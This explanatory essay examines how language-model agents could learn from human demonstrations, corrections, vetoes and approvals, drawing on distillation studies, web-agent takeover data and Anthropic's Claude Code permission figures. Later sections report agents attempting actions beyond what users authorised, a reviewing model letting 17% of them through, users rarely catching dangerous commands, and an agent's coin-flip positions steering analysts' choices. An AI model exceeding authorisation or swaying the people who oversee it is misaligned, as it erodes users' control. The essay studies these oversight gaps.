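People give software the same kinds of signals they give robots. A *language model* writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model *agent* can also use tools by writing commands that run programs, edit files or click on web pages. The agent's state is the whole transcript so far, including the user's request, its own earlier text and the results of its commands. Its action is the next token or, on a larger scale, the next command.

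Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up disk space, and the agent must not delete customer records.

| Signal | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | An expert, who may be a person or a stronger model, does the whole task. | A complete transcript |
| Correction | The user edits the agent's clean-up script, or takes over and finishes the job. | The agent's version and the user's, or the user's own commands |
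| Veto | The agent asks to delete a folder, and the user refuses or presses stop. | The command, with the label "denied", or the point where the agent stopped |
| Non-intervention | The user lets the agent run without asking for permission. | The agent's commands, with no labels |

An approval is hard to place in this table. A user who clicks "yes" has acted, unlike a supervisor who watches in silence, but the click doesn't show that they read the command.

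### Grading the learner's own text

A model trained only on expert transcripts also has a distribution shift problem, because when it is used it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Language-model researchers often call this *exposure bias*.

*On-policy distillation* deals with it much as DAgger does. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model then grades every token, which would be far too much work for a person. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers have used the method. The grade for each token is

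ln(teacher's probability for the token) − ln(student's probability for the token)

Suppose the student gives "delete" a probability of 0.5 as its next word and "list" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.6. If the student writes "delete", the grade is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3. If it writes "list", the grade is ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1. Training makes tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely (*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2026), so a very negative grade is a little like a veto.

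*Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) sets out the standard form of on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's in the states that the student reaches. For example, in a given state a teacher might make a backup 50% of the time, ask the user 49% of the time and delete the files immediately 1% of the time. A student that always makes a backup has a divergence of ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, while one that always deletes the files has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6.

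The student is therefore penalised heavily for doing what the teacher would rarely do, but *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that there is little direct penalty for missing teacher behaviour that the student never tries. In our example, the student might never learn to ask the user. This imbalance should help with prohibitions, provided the teacher respects them and the student gets into situations where they apply. But as with demonstrations, the student can't tell whether an action the teacher avoids is forbidden or just not the best one.

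### Handing over partway through a task

The expert can also take control, as in a robot correction. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, tried this with agents that fix bugs in software:

1. The student starts work on a bug, and the program picks a random turn from 0 to 30.
2. At that turn, a stronger model takes over and works until the task ends. The program reformats the transcript for this expert but doesn't reveal that another model wrote the beginning.
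3. The program discards the transcript unless the repaired software passes all its tests. It also discards transcripts with the same action three times in a row, or 20 or more file-reading commands in a row.
4. The student trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns serve as context.

DAgger labels single actions, so it would not produce a finished repair to test. Lauffer and colleagues' method produces repairs that can be tested, but it loses DAgger's theoretical guarantee. Its handovers also happen at random, so their timing contains no information about what the student did wrong.

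In the main experiment, the student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. It had already trained on 2,000 transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also served as the expert. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real bugs.

| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert transcripts | 36.0% |
| 961 full transcripts and 961 corrected ones | 39.0% |
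| 2,000 full transcripts and 961 corrected ones | 40.0% |

The student fixed 23 more bugs when trained on the even mixture than when trained on 2,000 full transcripts, a gain of 4.6 percentage points from slightly fewer transcripts. The expert also had less to write in each corrected transcript, because the student had written the start. But this comparison leaves out the expert's work on failed attempts, which the program threw away.

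When the student also trained on its own turns, its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, erasing nearly all the benefit, even though every transcript ended in a successful repair. Mandlekar and colleagues' robot arm had benefited from copying its own unaided stretches, possibly because a person watched the arm and took over when it went wrong, whereas nobody checked the student's turns before a random handover. For a smaller student with 7 billion parameters, masking the student's turns made no difference. However, leaving in the repetitive transcripts cut its success rate on another set of bugs from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored before the extra training.

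Lauffer and colleagues also measured the distribution shift. They ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten bugs, converted the transcripts into lists of numbers and compared them turn by turn. The gap between students and expert grew sharply between about turn 10 and turn 30 and then kept growing, although the students had trained on the expert's transcripts. This suggests that later handovers should teach more. Handovers at turns 16 to 30 led to a success rate of 32.6%, compared with 31.0% for handovers at turns 0 to 6, but this difference of 8 bugs could easily be chance.

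Full transcripts may have taught the student to follow instructions better than the even mixture did. GPT-5 classified the failed repairs by cause and attributed 41% of them to ignored instructions before the extra training, 32% after the even mixture and 23% after 3,000 full transcripts. The experiment didn't test whether the student obeyed prohibitions. An agent could pass every software test even if it had deleted something elsewhere that the user wanted to keep.

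### Edits and explanations

When a user edits an agent's draft, the log contains both versions, showing what the user changed and what they preferred. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced the PRELUDE framework, in which the agent infers the preferences behind past edits and uses them to write later responses. Its algorithm, CIPHER, beat the alternatives on two writing tasks without retraining the language model. But GPT-4 simulated the user in both tasks, and the paper left tests with people to future work.

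An edit is ambiguous in the same way as a push on a robot arm. If a user deletes a client's name from a draft email, they may have a rule against naming clients, or they may have wanted a shorter sentence. The text they left alone is also weak evidence of what they want, because they may have skimmed it.

Users can explain an edit in words, but training on the explanation can teach more than the user meant. One method shows the feedback to a teacher model and then trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that this can pass on teacher preferences that the feedback doesn't support. If the feedback is "don't name clients", the student might also learn the teacher's tendency to use formal greetings. The paper proposes comparing the teacher's predictions before and after it receives the feedback, and using the change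 to decide which tokens to favour. The tendency to use formal greetings would appear in both sets of predictions, so it should mostly cancel out.

### When people take over from a web agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using an agent that operates websites. Each person did ten assigned tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own.

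People took over when the agent clicked the wrong thing, got stuck in a loop or couldn't handle a complicated page. They also took over because of preferences they hadn't mentioned, so an intervention can reveal what the original request left out. For example, someone might ask for toothpaste and name a brand only after seeing the agent choose a different one. Some people stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat, so these stops reflect the agent's earlier errors more than its current action.

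Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-on" users stepped in often. "Collaborative" users stepped in selectively and gave control back. "Takeover" users waited until late in the task and then tended to finish it themselves. "Hands-off" users hardly ever stepped in, and the researchers left them out of the prediction tests because their data had no interventions to predict.

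Even with this data, takeovers were hard to predict. After training on 1,247 steps, the best model was right on 85.3% of the test steps, the same as always predicting "no takeover". Its F1 score for takeovers, which combines the share of takeovers it caught with the share of its takeover predictions that were right, was 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.26 for predicting a takeover at every step. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 61 to 63 percentage points, but they compare against untrained models that did far worse than always predicting "no takeover".

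### Approvals and interruptions with experience

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for permission before each action by default when Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026. The study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The news site The Decoder, however, described experienced users as not intervening much more often. The interruption figures leave out denied permission requests. New users can veto actions by denying these requests, so the figures don't show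 that experienced users veto more in total. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. The common reasons were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
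| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

In the last three rows, which make up 19% of interruptions, the agent may have done nothing wrong. A method like RLIF, which penalises the step before every interruption, would penalise good work in many of these cases. None of the common reasons is specifically about a forbidden action, although some of the corrections may have involved one.

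Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. These stops are robot-gated, meaning that the agent decides when to involve a person, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

### How much an approval shows

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the figure was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Users may read plans more carefully than single commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with.

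Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Hyrax.dev reports that 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to promote a feature that replaces human approval, and the paid testers may have had less at stake than people working on their own projects.

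People catch more dangerous commands when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and players caught two-thirds of them on average. The commands differed from those in Anthropic's test, but the gap between the two results suggests that many people who approve a dangerous command could have recognised it.

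We can use these figures to estimate how much evidence of safety an approval provides. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users deny 13.6% of the dangerous commands and 3% of the harmless ones. After an approval, the chance that the command was dangerous falls from 0.1% to 0.089%. If users deny only 5% of the dangerous commands, it falls to 0.098%, so the approval is almost no evidence of safety. Even at the 13.6% rate, a denial raises the chance to only 0.45%, which means that more than 99% of denials would concern harmless commands. Users may have had good reasons for those denials, but a learner that took each one as a safety rule would learn many false rules.

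People who check an agent's results carefully don't always check its actions as carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

Approvals can also reflect the agent's preferences instead of the user's. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent. For each of several decisions with two defensible answers, a coin flip determined which one the agent argued for. On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. An agent that learned from these choices would mostly learn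 the results of the coin flips.

Some logged actions were taken without a new human decision. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that a permission request in Claude Code can include the option "Yes, and don't ask again", so one click can approve many later actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal sessions in current versions start in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

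That second model can also treat a user's approval as covering more than the user agreed to. In March, Anthropic reported that the model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar earlier.

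### What a denial teaches

Anthropic used those 52 actions as test cases. It collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it. Anthropic writes that it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but it does not disclose in either the February study or the March article whether it trains its models on users' approvals, denials or interruptions.

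If a developer did train on denials, the agent might learn a rule that is too narrow or too broad. Suppose the user refuses to let our agent delete a folder of customer records. At least three rules fit this denial, and two further situations would tell them apart:

| Rule the agent learns | Would it overwrite the customer database? | Would it delete temporary files? |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't delete this folder" | Yes | Yes |
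| "Don't destroy records that nobody can restore" | No | Yes |
| "Don't delete anything" | Yes | No |

A test of what an agent learns from denials would therefore need both harmful actions that look different from the denied ones and harmless actions that look similar. It would also have to begin in a new session, because in the original session the denial is part of the transcript, and the agent can take it into account without having learned anything lasting.
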